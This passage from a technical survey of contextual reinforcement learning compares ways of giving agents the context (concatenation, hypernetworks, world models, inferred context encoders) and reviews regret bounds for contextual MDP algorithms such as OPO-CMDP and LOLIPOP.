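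Smirnov and colleagues removed most of this evidence by moving the agent to a random position and direction every two steps, and the measure rose to 0.72. In another example, where the context sets how often actions fail, the measure was about 0.06 whether or not they accounted for the evidence from the state, because the contexts differ so little. All their agents acted at random, and they measured predictions rather than returns. A trained policy visits different states, so the context could be more or less useful to it.

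### Concatenation, encoders and hypernetworks

The most common way to provide the context is *concatenation*, which appends it to the state. The network's first layer then computes

$$W_s s + W_c c + b,$$

where $W_s$ and $W_c$ are weight matrices and $b$ is a constant vector. Since $c$ is fixed during an episode, $W_c c$ is also a constant. The context therefore only shifts the inputs of the first layer's neurons, and the later layers have to turn this shift into different behaviour.

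This can be a problem when the context reverses the effect of an action. Suppose an agent has to push an object from position $s$ back to 0, and the context $c$ is $1$ if the motor is wired normally and $-1$ if it is wired backwards. A good action is $a = -cs$. No single layer of the form above can compute $cs$, although a deeper network can approximate it.

A separate encoder makes such products easier. One network processes the state and another the context, and the policy combines their outputs. In a design called cGate, the policy multiplies them element by element,

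$$a = f\big(\phi(s) \odot g(c)\big),$$

where $\phi$ and $g$ are the two encoders and $f$ is the rest of the policy. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021), in *CARL*, had already reported early evidence that learning to represent the state separately from the context-dependent policy improves generalization.

An encoder can also handle contexts that are not short lists of numbers. In a Super Mario experiment from *Contextualize Me*, the context was the grid of random noise from which a program had generated the level. The agent processed this grid with a convolutional network, the type normally used for images. After training on 16 levels, agents with and without the context did about equally well on those levels, but those with it got further on 16 new ones.

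A *hypernetwork* goes further and produces some of the policy's weights. Beukman and colleagues' version, the Decision Adapter, works as follows:

1. The hypernetwork $H$ takes the context and outputs a list of weights, $\theta = H(c)$.
2. These weights define a small network, the adapter $A_\theta$, which sits between two layers of the policy.
3. The adapter transforms the output $x$ of the earlier layer, and the next layer receives $x + A_\theta(x)$.

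The policy's other weights are the same in every context, so the agent can reuse most of what it learns across contexts. In the motor example, the hypernetwork could output the weight $-c$, and the adapter would multiply the state by it.

Beukman and colleagues compared these designs using SAC and networks of about the same size. In one task the agent has to keep a number $x$ close to 0, and its action $a$ changes $x$ at the rate $ca$, where $c$ is the context. When $c$ changes sign, the agent has to reverse its action. The agents trained on $c$ values of −5, −1, 1 and 5 and were tested on 201 values between −10 and 10. An agent without the context did badly, concatenation and cGate did reasonably well, and the Decision Adapter did best. Most of the designs that used the context worked on the training values, and the adapter had the highest return outside the training range.

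The adapter was also much less sensitive to irrelevant features. In CartPole, it did better with 100 irrelevant features than concatenation did with 20. Without any irrelevant features, concatenation, cGate and the adapter performed about equally well. But the adapter takes longer to train, and it performs worse if the context is noisy or is scaled very differently than in training.

### Putting the context into a world model

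Some agents also learn a *world model*, a network that predicts the next observation and reward after each action. Dreamer, a well-known agent of this kind, trains its policy on episodes simulated by the world model. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid et al., 2024) compared three versions of Dreamer. One doesn't receive the context, one receives it appended to each observation, and one has it built into the world model.

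Appending the context has a drawback here. The simulated episodes contain no real observations, so the model has to preserve the context in its internal memory, and the policy can use only what the memory retains. In the third version, the model instead receives the context again at every step,

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, c),$$

where $h_t$ is its memory and $z_{t-1}$ summarizes the previous observation. The policy and the parts that predict observations and rewards also receive $c$ directly.

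Prasanna and colleagues trained each version in 100 contexts. They varied gravity and pole length in CartPole, and gravity and motor strength in Walker. Inside the training range, every version scored at least 0.95 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an agent trained for that context. The table shows the scores when both features were outside that range.

| Task and type of observation | No context | Appended to observation | Built into world model |
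|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, measurements | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| CartPole, images | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Walker, measurements | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Walker, images | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The context helped most in CartPole with images, though even the best version scored only a third of what a specialist would. When Prasanna and colleagues tested the models on a pole longer than any in training, the version with the appended context redrew it at the longest training length. The third version added some pixels to the top of the pole, so it had learned at least roughly what a greater length means.

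In Walker with measurements, by contrast, the agent without the context did best and the version with the context in its world model did worst. The order was reversed when only the strength of the motors varied. The agent without the context then scored 0.57, the third version 0.60, and the version with the context in its world model 0.67. It is therefore hard to predict from one set of features whether the context will help with another.

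The "no context" Dreamer agent may infer the context during the episode, because it has a memory and its policy is history-dependent. The context would probably look more useful in a comparison with a memoryless agent, such as an ordinary SAC agent.

### Learning to infer the context

Many methods train an encoder to infer the context from recent transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The encoder compresses these transitions into a few numbers, which a second network uses to predict the effect of the next action. For the predictions to be accurate, the numbers have to capture properties such as mass or friction, even if the encoder isn't given their values.

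*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* adds such an encoder to Dreamer. Dreamer's memory also has to track positions, speeds and noise, which can leave less room for information about the context. The paper reports returns up to 96.4% higher than those of agents without the context. It also reports that, outside the training range, the method often beat agents that received the true context.

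Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that predicting the dynamics is the wrong goal for the encoder, because a policy needs to know only about differences that affect its own behaviour. They therefore train the encoder together with the policy, updating the encoder's weights to improve the agent's actions. The encoder processes up to 20 transitions, averages the results and outputs two numbers, which the policy receives along with the state.

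The baselines were an agent with no context, one with the true context appended to the state, and one with an encoder trained to predict the dynamics. All used SAC with the same settings. The table shows the area under each agent's training curve, in thousands, which is larger when the agent learns faster or reaches a higher final return.

| Task and varying feature | No context | True context | Encoder trained on predictions | Encoder trained with the policy |
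|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, time step | 287 | 284 | 285 | 286 |
| Pendulum, length | −116 | −81 | −109 | −79 |
| MountainCar, engine power | 2 | 1,105 | 104 | 511 |
| Ant, torso mass | 58 | −21 | 54 | 62 |

On CartPole and Pendulum, the agent with Ndir and colleagues' encoder performed about as well as the agent given the true context. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it did far better, and the agent given the true context did worse than the one given no context. This is possibly because the masses ranged from 25 to 75, far larger than typical joint angles, and networks often train poorly when their inputs differ greatly in size.

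In MountainCar, a car has to get up a steep hill, and negative engine power makes it drive in the opposite direction. The agent therefore badly needs the context, and giving it the true value helped about twice as much as giving it the inferred one.

Ndir and colleagues then compared the two encoders in contexts inside and outside the training range. A score of 0 matches the performance of random play, and 1 matches that of an agent trained only with the feature's normal value.

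| Task | Trained with the policy, inside | Trained with the policy, outside | Trained on predictions, inside | Trained on predictions, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Pendulum | 1.01 | −0.03 | 0.47 | −0.48 |
| MountainCar | 0.32 | −0.12 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Ant | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Training the encoder with the policy helped in three of the four tasks. In MountainCar it led to worse test performance, despite much faster learning in training. This may be because an encoder that captures only what matters for the training contexts discards information that becomes important elsewhere. The test is also harder for the encoder. In training it could use transitions from any past episode in the same context, but in the test it could use only those from the current episode, and at the first step it had none.

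### Contexts that reverse the effect of actions

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (February 2026) combines an inferred context with a hypernetwork. It focuses on sudden changes in what actions do, such as motors that run backwards or two controls that swap places. A compromise between opposite actions is useless here, because a push to the left and an equal push to the right average to zero.

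An encoder turns the recent transitions into eight numbers. A hypernetwork converts these into the weights of an adapter shared by the policy, a network that estimates future reward, and a network that predicts the next change in state. Only the errors of the state-prediction network train the encoder and the hypernetwork, so the adapters describe the dynamics and aren't distorted by noisy reward signals. During training, the method also blanks out random parts of the transitions so that the encoder doesn't rely too heavily on any one part.

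For each task, agents were trained in 20 contexts and tested in 20 new ones inside the training range and 20 outside it. The table gives scores averaged over all three sets and scaled so that tasks are comparable. The last two columns separate tasks in which one memoryless policy can do well in every context from tasks in which no such policy can.

| Source of context | How the policy uses it | All tasks | One policy can do well | No single policy does well |
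|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not at all | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| True value | Concatenation | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| True value | Decision Adapter | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Inferred | Concatenation | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Inferred | Shared hypernetwork | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Concatenating the true context raises the score from 0.41 to 0.74 on tasks where no single policy does well in every context, but doesn't improve it on tasks where one policy can. An average over both kinds of task would therefore be a poor measure of the context's value in either.

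The table also allows two fair comparisons between true and inferred contexts. With concatenation, the true context scores 0.73 and the inferred one 0.72, a difference well within the margin of error. With hypernetworks, the true context scores 0.76 and the inferred one 0.79. The two hypernetwork methods are less closely matched, because the Decision Adapter, which receives the true context, uses separate hypernetworks for the policy and the reward estimates and doesn't learn from predictions. Its lower score may be due to these differences rather than to any disadvantage of the true context.

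The shared hypernetwork did better overall than both true-context methods, inside and outside the training range. In the held-out tests, it beat concatenation by 11.5% on average and the Decision Adapter by 4.6%. It wasn't the best method everywhere, and on Walker an agent with no context was good enough.

### A memory that adds up transitions

In the method that Hwang and colleagues published in May 2026, the agent's memory is a sum. A network $E$ turns each transition $x_i$ into a vector, and the agent adds these up:

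$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} E(x_i).$$

This suits a fixed context because the belief doesn't depend on the order of the transitions. In the noisy coin game from the previous section, one number would be enough. Let $E(x) = 1$ if a step favours context 0 and $-1$ if it favours context 1, and let $m_t$ be the sum of these values up to step $t$. Each step multiplies or divides the odds of context 0 by 4, so the belief in context 0 is $4^{m_t}/(1 + 4^{m_t})$.

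The sum can grow throughout the episode, so the method rescales it to a fixed length before the policy uses it. Rescaling alone would make one favourable step look the same as two, so the method first adds a constant vector to preserve the difference.

The sum also takes little compute. Updating it takes the same time at every step, whereas a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has to process a growing history. Hwang and colleagues prove that a large enough sum can represent the best history-dependent policy if that policy is continuous, though training may not find it.

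They compared the method with a transformer, an LSTM (an older kind of network with memory) and a policy without memory. On four simulated walking and running tasks, it did about as well as the other methods with memory. On ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, it learned faster and earned more reward. In the Active T-Maze, the sum kept working in corridors of up to 600 steps. The LSTM got worse at 600, and the transformer did worse than it had in a version of the task where it didn't have to seek out the goal's location.

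These results show that a simple memory can compete with more complicated ones, but some of the evidence is weak because there were few runs. Each method had three runs on the robot tasks, and the maze results come from the better of two. Hwang and colleagues didn't include an agent that sees the true context, so their experiments don't measure how much return the agent loses by having to infer it. They also used only Meta-World's training tasks, not its separate test tasks, so the Meta-World results don't measure performance in contexts outside the training range.

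### Why an inferred context can beat the true one

None of these results contradicts $V_{\text{hist}} \le V_{\text{aware}}$, because a trained agent rarely earns the highest return its kind of policy allows. Let $e_{\text{hist}}$ and $e_{\text{aware}}$ be the amounts by which two trained agents fall short of these maximums. The agent that infers the context earns more whenever

$$e_{\text{aware}} - e_{\text{hist}} > V_{\text{aware}} - V_{\text{hist}}.$$

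Suppose the best context-aware policy has a return of 1,000 and the best history-dependent policy has a return of 990, because it needs a few steps to identify the context. If training leaves the context-aware agent 60 points below its best and the history-dependent agent 30 points below, their returns are 940 and 960. When the context is easy to identify, the gap between the best returns is small, and a modest difference in how well the agents train can reverse their order.

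An encoder can make training easier because it can learn from every transition, including those that earn no reward, and can give similar outputs for contexts that call for similar actions. The shared hypernetwork's encoder retained less information about the true context than a simpler encoder did, yet agents using it earned more reward. This encoder's eight outputs form two groups of four that each add up to 1, so an unusual test context can't give the policy an input of unfamiliar size, as an unusually large mass could if the policy received it directly.

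A context-aware agent could have most of these advantages too. It could pass the true context through an encoder, rescale it and learn from predictions. Biedenkapp notes that appending the context can require very different training settings, so an untuned agent with concatenation gives a poor estimate of $V_{\text{aware}}$. To measure the benefit of the true context itself, an experimenter would have to change only the source of the context and tune both agents equally well.

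## How fast can an agent learn when each episode's context is announced?

Neural networks often make poor use of a context they receive. Learning theorists set that problem aside and ask how much reward an agent has to lose while it learns. Suppose the agent sees the context $c_k$ before episode $k$, chooses a policy $\pi_k$, and then observes the states and rewards of that episode. Its regret after $K$ episodes is

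$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\max_{\pi} J(\pi; c_k) - J(\pi_k; c_k)\Big].$$

The benchmark is the best context-aware policy, as in Hallak and colleagues' analysis of hidden contexts. Here the agent sees the context too, so its average loss per episode relative to the benchmark can shrink towards zero.

### The cost of treating contexts separately

In a single MDP, good algorithms have a regret of about $B\sqrt{K}$, where $B$ depends on the numbers of states, actions and steps. An agent that faces $N$ equally common contexts could run a separate copy of such an algorithm for each one. Each copy then gets $K/N$ episodes, and the total regret is about

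$$N \times B\sqrt{K/N} = B\sqrt{NK}.$$

This is $\sqrt{N}$ times the regret in a single MDP, so with a million contexts the regret is a thousand times as large. If there are more contexts than episodes, as when no two patients have the same medical record, the agent may never see a context twice. Learning each context separately then achieves nothing, and the regret can grow in proportion to $K$.

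To do better, the agent has to apply what it learns in one context to others. Most theory does this with a *function class*, a set of candidate models from which the agent picks one that fits its data. Each candidate specifies the dynamics and rewards in every context, so data from any context can be evidence against it. If one candidate is correct, $\sqrt{L}$ typically replaces $\sqrt{N}$ in the regret, where $L$ is the natural logarithm of the number of candidates. The logarithm appears because informative data can rule out a large share of the wrong candidates at once.

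A class with $L = 50$ contains about $5 \times 10^{21}$ candidates, but $\sqrt{50}$ is only about 7, while the square root for a million separate contexts is 1,000. If the two bounds were otherwise equal, an agent using the class would need 20,000 times fewer episodes to bring its average loss down to a given level.

A function class is useful only if it rules out some possibilities. In the earlier example with ten-entry answer keys, there are $2^{10N}$ ways to assign keys to $N$ contexts. A class that allows all of them has $L \approx 6.9N$, which is larger than $N$, and sharing data across contexts gains nothing.

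### Smooth and linear families

The early results use a formula to restrict the family of MDPs. Modi and colleagues first assume that similar contexts have similar MDPs: if two contexts are a distance $x$ apart, their rewards and next-state probabilities differ by at most a known multiple of $x$. Their algorithm, Cover-Rmax, divides the range of contexts into small balls and treats all contexts in a ball as having the same MDP. Until it has enough data about an action in some state, it assumes that the action earns the maximum reward. This optimism leads the agent to explore the parts of the MDP where it has little data.

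Modi and colleagues bound the number of bad episodes, in which the policy earns at least $\varepsilon$ less reward per step than the best one. The bound is proportional to the number of balls, which grows exponentially with the number of context features. If an episode has 10 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the "known multiple" is 1, the balls need a radius of 0.00125. When the context is one number between 0 and 1, 400 balls are enough. When it consists of four such numbers, and distance means the largest difference in any of them, the algorithm needs $400^4$ balls, or about 26 billion.

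A better algorithm can't avoid this growth. Modi and colleagues place difficult MDPs at contexts just far enough apart that smoothness doesn't constrain how the MDPs relate. The agent has to learn each one separately, so the number of bad episodes must grow at least in proportion to the number of balls.

They then make a stronger assumption, which is that every MDP is a mixture of $d$ unknown base MDPs. The context is the list of mixing weights:

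$$T_c(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i\, T_i(s' \mid s,a), \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i = 1.$$

For example, a patient might respond 70% according to one typical pattern and 30% according to another. Every patient provides evidence about the same base patterns, even if their mixing weights differ widely. The agent can estimate the patterns by linear regression, and the bound on the number of bad episodes grows at most as $d^4$ instead of exponentially.

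In *No-regret Exploration in Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, Modi and Tewari (2019) prove a regret bound of about $dSH^2\sqrt{AK}$ for this mixture model, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than about $H\sqrt{dSAK}$, so the first bound can be improved by at most a factor of about $H\sqrt{dS}$. They then study a more flexible model, in which the context doesn't have to be a list of mixing weights. This model computes a score for each possible next state as a weighted sum of the context features, then converts the scores into probabilities. Its regret bound is $S^2$ times as large and contains a constant that can grow exponentially with the size of the weights and features.

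Both results hold for any sequence of contexts, even one that an adversary chooses. But they apply only to finitely many states. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity Characterization for Linear Contextual MDPs*, allow infinitely many by describing each state and action with $d$ known features. They consider two models:

$$\text{Model I:}\quad T_c(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a,c),\, \mu(s')\rangle, \qquad \text{Model II:}\quad T_c(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a),\, \mu(s',c)\rangle.$$

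The brackets denote a weighted sum of the features $\phi$ with unknown weights $\mu$. In Model I, the features depend on the context, but the weights are the same in every context. This might suit a recommendation system in which users have different characteristics but each characteristic has the same effect on everyone. In Model II, the features are the same in every context and their weights vary, as when a car drives through different traffic patterns.

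To bring the average loss per episode below $\varepsilon$, their algorithm for Model I needs on the order of $H^4 d^3 L/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For Model II, $L$ becomes $L^2$ and the number is multiplied by roughly $A\,p_{\max}/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest probability densities with which any policy reaches any state. Deng and colleagues conclude that learning is much more efficient with varying features than with varying weights. However, they show only that their guarantee is better for Model I, not that every algorithm must do worse on Model II.

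Model I is also more restrictive than it looks. With finitely many states, the usual choice is one feature per state-action pair. Qian, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2024) point out in *Offline Oracle-Efficient Learning for Contextual MDPs via Layerwise Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* that these features don't depend on the context, so the dynamics can't either. Richer features avoid the problem but increase $d$. For example, one can write a mixture of five base MDPs as an instance of Model I, but with 100 states and 10 actions this takes 5,000 features, so $d^3$ is about $10^{11}$.

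### Realizability and regression oracles

Later work replaces these formulas with an arbitrary function class. It usually needs two assumptions. The first is *realizability*, which means that the true dynamics and rewards are in the class. If they aren't, the agent may settle on the least wrong candidate and keep making errors even with more data.

The second assumption is a *regression oracle*, a subroutine that finds a well-fitting candidate. Theorists treat it as a black box to study exploration separately from model fitting. An *offline* oracle receives all the data at once and returns the best-fitting candidate. For rewards, this candidate has the smallest total squared error, and for dynamics, it assigns the highest probability to the observed transitions. An *online* oracle must predict each outcome before seeing it and keep its total error close to that of the best candidate in hindsight.

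An offline oracle can make far more mistakes than an online one. Suppose there are a million contexts and a million candidates, and candidate $i$ predicts that a certain action fails in context $i$ and works in all the others. After the action has worked in some contexts, many candidates still fit the data perfectly, and an offline oracle may return any of them, such as candidate 734. If an adversary then picks context 734 and the action works there, the prediction is wrong. The adversary can repeat this with each candidate the oracle returns, for nearly a million episodes. An online oracle that takes a majority vote among the remaining candidates makes at most one mistake, because the majority always predicts that the action works.

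If the contexts are random and equally likely, the offline oracle also works, because the chance that its candidate is wrong on the next context is at most two in a million. Random contexts therefore allow the use of offline oracles, which resemble ordinary training on stored data. The best fit can be computed exactly for some classes, such as linear functions, but training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find it.

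### Four algorithms for random contexts

Even with random contexts, the oracle's fit is reliable only for the kinds of situations the agent has visited. If the agent has rarely entered some room, the best-fitting model may be badly wrong about it. In a single MDP, an algorithm can count its visits to each state and explore where the count is low, but these counts can't guide exploration in a new context because they are always zero.

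The usual solution is a *counterfactual* count. The agent calculates how often its past policies would have visited a state if every past episode had had the current context. Where the count is low, the fitted model may be unreliable. But the calculation requires the true dynamics, which the agent is still learning. The four algorithms below handle this problem differently. Orin Levy is the first author of three of the papers, so the algorithms are easiest to tell apart by name.

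**RM-UCDD.** *Optimism in Face of a Context* (Levy and Mansour, 2022) avoids the calculation by assuming *minimum reachability*, which means that in every context, every policy reaches every state with probability at least $p_{\min}$. The agent then reaches each state often enough whatever it does, so it only has to vary its actions to explore. Few realistic problems satisfy this assumption. In a maze where moves always succeed, for example, an agent that turns left never visits the rooms on the right, so $p_{\min}$ is zero.

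Levy and Mansour also sketch a version without the assumption. It fits models in which each move has a small chance of leading to a random state. This makes every state reachable but introduces an error, and balancing reachability against this error gives regret that grows as $K^{3/4}$ rather than $\sqrt{K}$. After a million episodes, $K^{3/4}$ is about 32 times as large as $\sqrt{K}$.

**E-UC³RL.** Levy, Cassel and colleagues (2022), in *Eluder-based Regret for Stochastic Contextual MDPs*, replace reachability with an assumption about the function class, which the designer can choose. They require its *Eluder dimension* to be small. Let an input $x$ consist of a state, an action and a context, and let $D$ measure the distance between two predictions. The input $x$ depends on earlier inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at scale $\varepsilon$ if, for every two candidates $P$ and $P'$,

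$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(P(x_i), P'(x_i)\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D\big(P(x), P'(x)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

An input $x$ depends on earlier inputs if candidates that agree on those inputs also agree on $x$. The Eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no input depends on the ones before it, at scales no smaller than a chosen minimum. It measures how many times a new input can have a value that the earlier data did not determine.

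The family with one exceptional context has an Eluder dimension of about a million, because two candidates can agree on any number of contexts and still disagree on the next one. Its $L$ is only about 14. E-UC³RL has a poor guarantee for this family, even though the exceptional context rarely appears when contexts are random.

LOLIPOP, an algorithm by Qian and colleagues, needs only realizability and an offline oracle. It divides learning into rounds of increasing length, and each round into $H$ parts, one for each step of the episode. In part $h$ it collects data about step $h$, calls the oracle, and keeps only the estimate for that step. To explore, it builds a set of policies that together reach the relevant states and picks among them at random, with lower probabilities for policies that look worse. When it estimates where a policy leads, it ignores transitions that are very hard to reach,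 because its estimates of them are unreliable.

LOLIPOP calls the oracle only about 170 times in a million episodes of 10 steps, while the other three algorithms refit their models after every episode. The tradeoff is a regret bound that grows quickly with the numbers of states and actions.

**OPO-CMDP**, from *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* (Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026), also needs no extra assumption, and its bound grows only as $\sqrt{SA}$. The table compares the four guarantees, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors. $L$ is the logarithm of the number of combined candidates for rewards and dynamics.

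| Algorithm | Extra assumption | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| RM-UCDD | Every policy reaches every state with probability at least $p_{\min}$ | $(H + 1/p_{\min})\,H S^{3/2}\sqrt{AKL}$ |
| E-UC³RL | Eluder dimension at most $d$ | $H^3\sqrt{d\,SAKL}$ |
| LOLIPOP | None | $H^{3.5}S^2A^{1.5}\sqrt{KL}$ |
| OPO-CMDP | None | $H^4\sqrt{SAKL}$ |

The powers of $H$ are not directly comparable because the papers scale rewards and count states differently. LOLIPOP's bound assumes that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, while the others allow a reward of up to 1 at every step. Three of the papers also assume that no state can occur at two different steps, so they count a room that the agent might enter at any of 10 steps as 10 states, while LOLIPOP counts it as one. With rewards of up to 1 per step and states counted LOLIPOP's way, the bounds for LOLIPOP and OPO-CMDP both contain $H^{4.5}$.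 They differ mainly in how they depend on the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states and 10 actions, LOLIPOP's bound is 10,000 times as large as OPO-CMDP's.

### How far the bounds are from the best possible

Levy and Mansour also prove a lower bound. They build a contextual MDP in which each state poses its own one-step problem and nothing the agent learns in one state helps in another. For every algorithm, some problem of this kind leads to a regret of at least about

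$$\sqrt{\frac{KHSA\,\ln G}{\ln A}},$$

where $G$ is the number of candidate reward functions for a single state. This holds even if the agent knows the dynamics.

The bound for OPO-CMDP exceeds this lower bound by a factor of $H^{3.5}$ and a further factor of roughly $\sqrt{S}$. Levy and colleagues describe the dependence on the horizon as the only difference, but the two bounds are stated using different measures of the function class's size. If each state can have any of $G$ reward functions, the whole class has $G^S$ members, and the logarithm of its size is $S \ln G$. In terms of the whole class, the lower bound is about $\sqrt{KHA\,L/\ln A}$, without the factor of $S$. Levy and Mansour make this conversion for their own bounds and list the dependence on $S$ as an open question.

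The factor of $H^4$ has a large effect in practice. If an episode has 10 steps, with 100 possible states at each step, 10 actions and $L = 50$, an agent can lose at most 10 per episode. The OPO-CMDP bound doesn't improve on that limit until the agent has played about 500 billion episodes.

Separate learning can even have the better guarantee. In the same units, an ordinary MDP has a regret of about $H\sqrt{SAK}$, so learning $N$ contexts separately gives a regret of $H\sqrt{N}\sqrt{SAK}$, compared with $H^4\sqrt{L}\sqrt{SAK}$ for OPO-CMDP. With a million contexts, $\sqrt{N} = 1{,}000$ while $H^3\sqrt{L} \approx 7{,}100$, so sharing data has the better guarantee only above about 50 million contexts. The high power of $H$ is probably due more to the proof than to the algorithm, since the lower bound contains only $\sqrt{H}$. Even so, comparing only $\sqrt{N}$ with $\sqrt{L}$ overstates the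 benefit of sharing data that theorists have proved so far.

### OPO-CMDP step by step

Like PPO, OPO-CMDP improves a policy in small steps instead of computing a new one from scratch. It uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so lower is better. When a new context $c$ arrives, it does the following.

1. **Fit the losses and dynamics.** Offline oracles pick the candidates that best fit all past episodes. Together they give an estimated loss $\hat\ell_c(s,a)$ and estimated dynamics $\hat T_c$ for the new context.

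2. **Estimate past visits.** For each state and action, the algorithm calculates how often its past policies would have been there under this context:
$$n(s,a) = \sum_{i} \Pr\big(\text{visit } (s,a) \text{ under policy } \pi^i_c \text{ and dynamics } \hat T_c\big).$$

3. **Add a bonus where the number is small.** The bonus is
$$b(s,a) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\beta/2}{1 + n(s,a)}\right\},$$
where $\beta$ is a constant of order $\sqrt{K}$. With $\beta = 20$, four expected visits give the maximum bonus of 1, and 99 visits give 0.1. The algorithm subtracts the bonus from the estimated loss, which makes unfamiliar actions look attractive. It actually uses two such bonuses, one for errors in the losses and one for errors in the dynamics. It multiplies the second by $2H$, because a wrong prediction of the next state can affect the rest of the episode.

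4. **Evaluate the current policy.** Working backwards from the last step, the algorithm computes $\hat Q(s,a)$, the optimistic estimate of the total loss from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy.

5. **Update the policy.** It shifts probability towards actions with a lower estimated loss:
$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, e^{-\eta \hat Q(s,a)}.$$
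If two actions are equally likely, their estimated losses are 2 and 4, and $\eta = 0.5$, the new probabilities are about 73% and 27%.

This update needs an old policy for the new context, which the algorithm doesn't have yet. It therefore starts from a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random and repeats steps 2 to 5 once for each past episode, using the models it had fitted at that time. This produces the policy it would have reached by updating for this context since the first episode, so it never has to store a policy for every possible context.

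OPO-CMDP improves on E-UC³RL mainly in step 2. E-UC³RL estimates each past policy's visits with the model from that policy's episode. These models can change abruptly as data arrive, and E-UC³RL relies on the Eluder dimension to limit how often this happens. OPO-CMDP instead uses the most recent model for all the policies in the sum. That model can be wrong in some contexts, but the oracle guarantees that it is accurate on average, so the contexts where it is badly wrong add little to the total regret.

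Each step of Levy and colleagues' algorithm is simpler than LOLIPOP's, and they call their approach computationally superior. But the algorithm replays the past, which takes more computation with every episode. Over a million episodes, it performs about 500 billion policy updates, whereas LOLIPOP's work per episode grows only with the logarithm of $K$. Levy and colleagues list avoiding the counterfactual visit calculations as a problem for future work.

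### Contexts chosen by an adversary

None of the four guarantees covers an adversary who can pick the contexts where the fitted model is wrong. Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Rate Optimal Regret for Adversarial Contextual MDPs Using Online Function Approximation*, handle this case with online oracles. They can't calculate how uncertain the model is about a given context, so their algorithm, OMG-CMDP!, has no bonus for unfamiliar states. It instead chooses the visit probabilities $q_h(s,a)$ for each step $h$ that maximize

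$$\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,\hat r_c(s,a) \;+\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{h,s,a} \log q_h(s,a),$$

and then follows the policy that produces them. The first sum is the estimated return. The second falls towards minus infinity if any visit probability approaches zero, so the policy keeps visiting every state and action that the model considers reachable. The constant $\gamma$ grows with the planned number of episodes, which makes this exploration weaker when there is more time to learn.

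For finite function classes, the regret is about $H^{2.5}\sqrt{SAK(L + H)}$. This bound is better than OPO-CMDP's, even though adversarial contexts are harder and include random ones as a special case, because it assumes a stronger oracle. The majority vote in the earlier example has to track every remaining candidate, which is easy for a million candidates but infeasible for $5 \times 10^{21}$. Some classes, such as linear functions, have efficient online methods, but for a general class the bound may depend on an oracle that is infeasible to run.

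### When the context only limits the actions

Learning is much easier if the dynamics and rewards are the same in every context. In *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), the context determines only where the episode starts and which actions are available in each state. For example, a robot arm may have a jammed joint, or a shop may have run out of some products. Every episode provides data about the same transitions, so the agent needs no function class and only has to plan again with the actions available in that episode.

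When an adversary chooses among $N$ contexts, the regret is about $\sqrt{SAH^3K\log N}$. When contexts are random, it is about $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, which is the best possible rate for a single MDP, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $S$ counts a state only once even if it occurs at several steps. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, this bound starts to be useful after about 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding number for OPO-CMDP was 500 billion, though OPO-CMDP addresses a far more general problem.

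The announcement is essential because an agent that knows in advance which actions are available in each state can avoid routes that lead to a state where the action it needs is missing. The paper cites a lower bound for agents that learn which actions are available in a state only when they get there. Their regret can be as large as $\sqrt{HK\,2^{A/2}}$, which is exponential in the number of actions.

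### What low regret means for new contexts

The agent has to choose its policy before it plays the episode, often in a context it has never seen. When contexts are drawn at random, low regret therefore means that the agent generalizes well on average. Suppose its expected regret is 10,000 after a million episodes. If we pick one of those episodes at random and freeze the rule the agent was using to turn contexts into policies, that rule's expected loss in a new context from the same distribution is 0.01. Unlike the bounds for a fixed set of training contexts, this result also accounts for how the agent collected its data.

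An average loss of 0.01 can hide failures in rare contexts. If the agent loses the full return of 10 in one context out of every thousand and nothing elsewhere, it would earn no reward on a test distribution made up only of those contexts. A guarantee for adversarial contexts covers changes in the distribution, provided that realizability still holds, but it limits only the total loss over the whole sequence, so the agent could still do badly in the next episode.

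An agent with low regret can keep having bad episodes forever. Modi and Tewari point out that its average loss can still go to zero if those episodes become rare enough. For example, an agent that loses 10 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a regret of 10,000 after a million episodes. Modi and Tewari therefore also bound the number of bad episodes for their algorithm, but this bound grows slowly with $K$. Whether bad episodes ever stop could matter a great deal to a doctor, even if the average loss is small.

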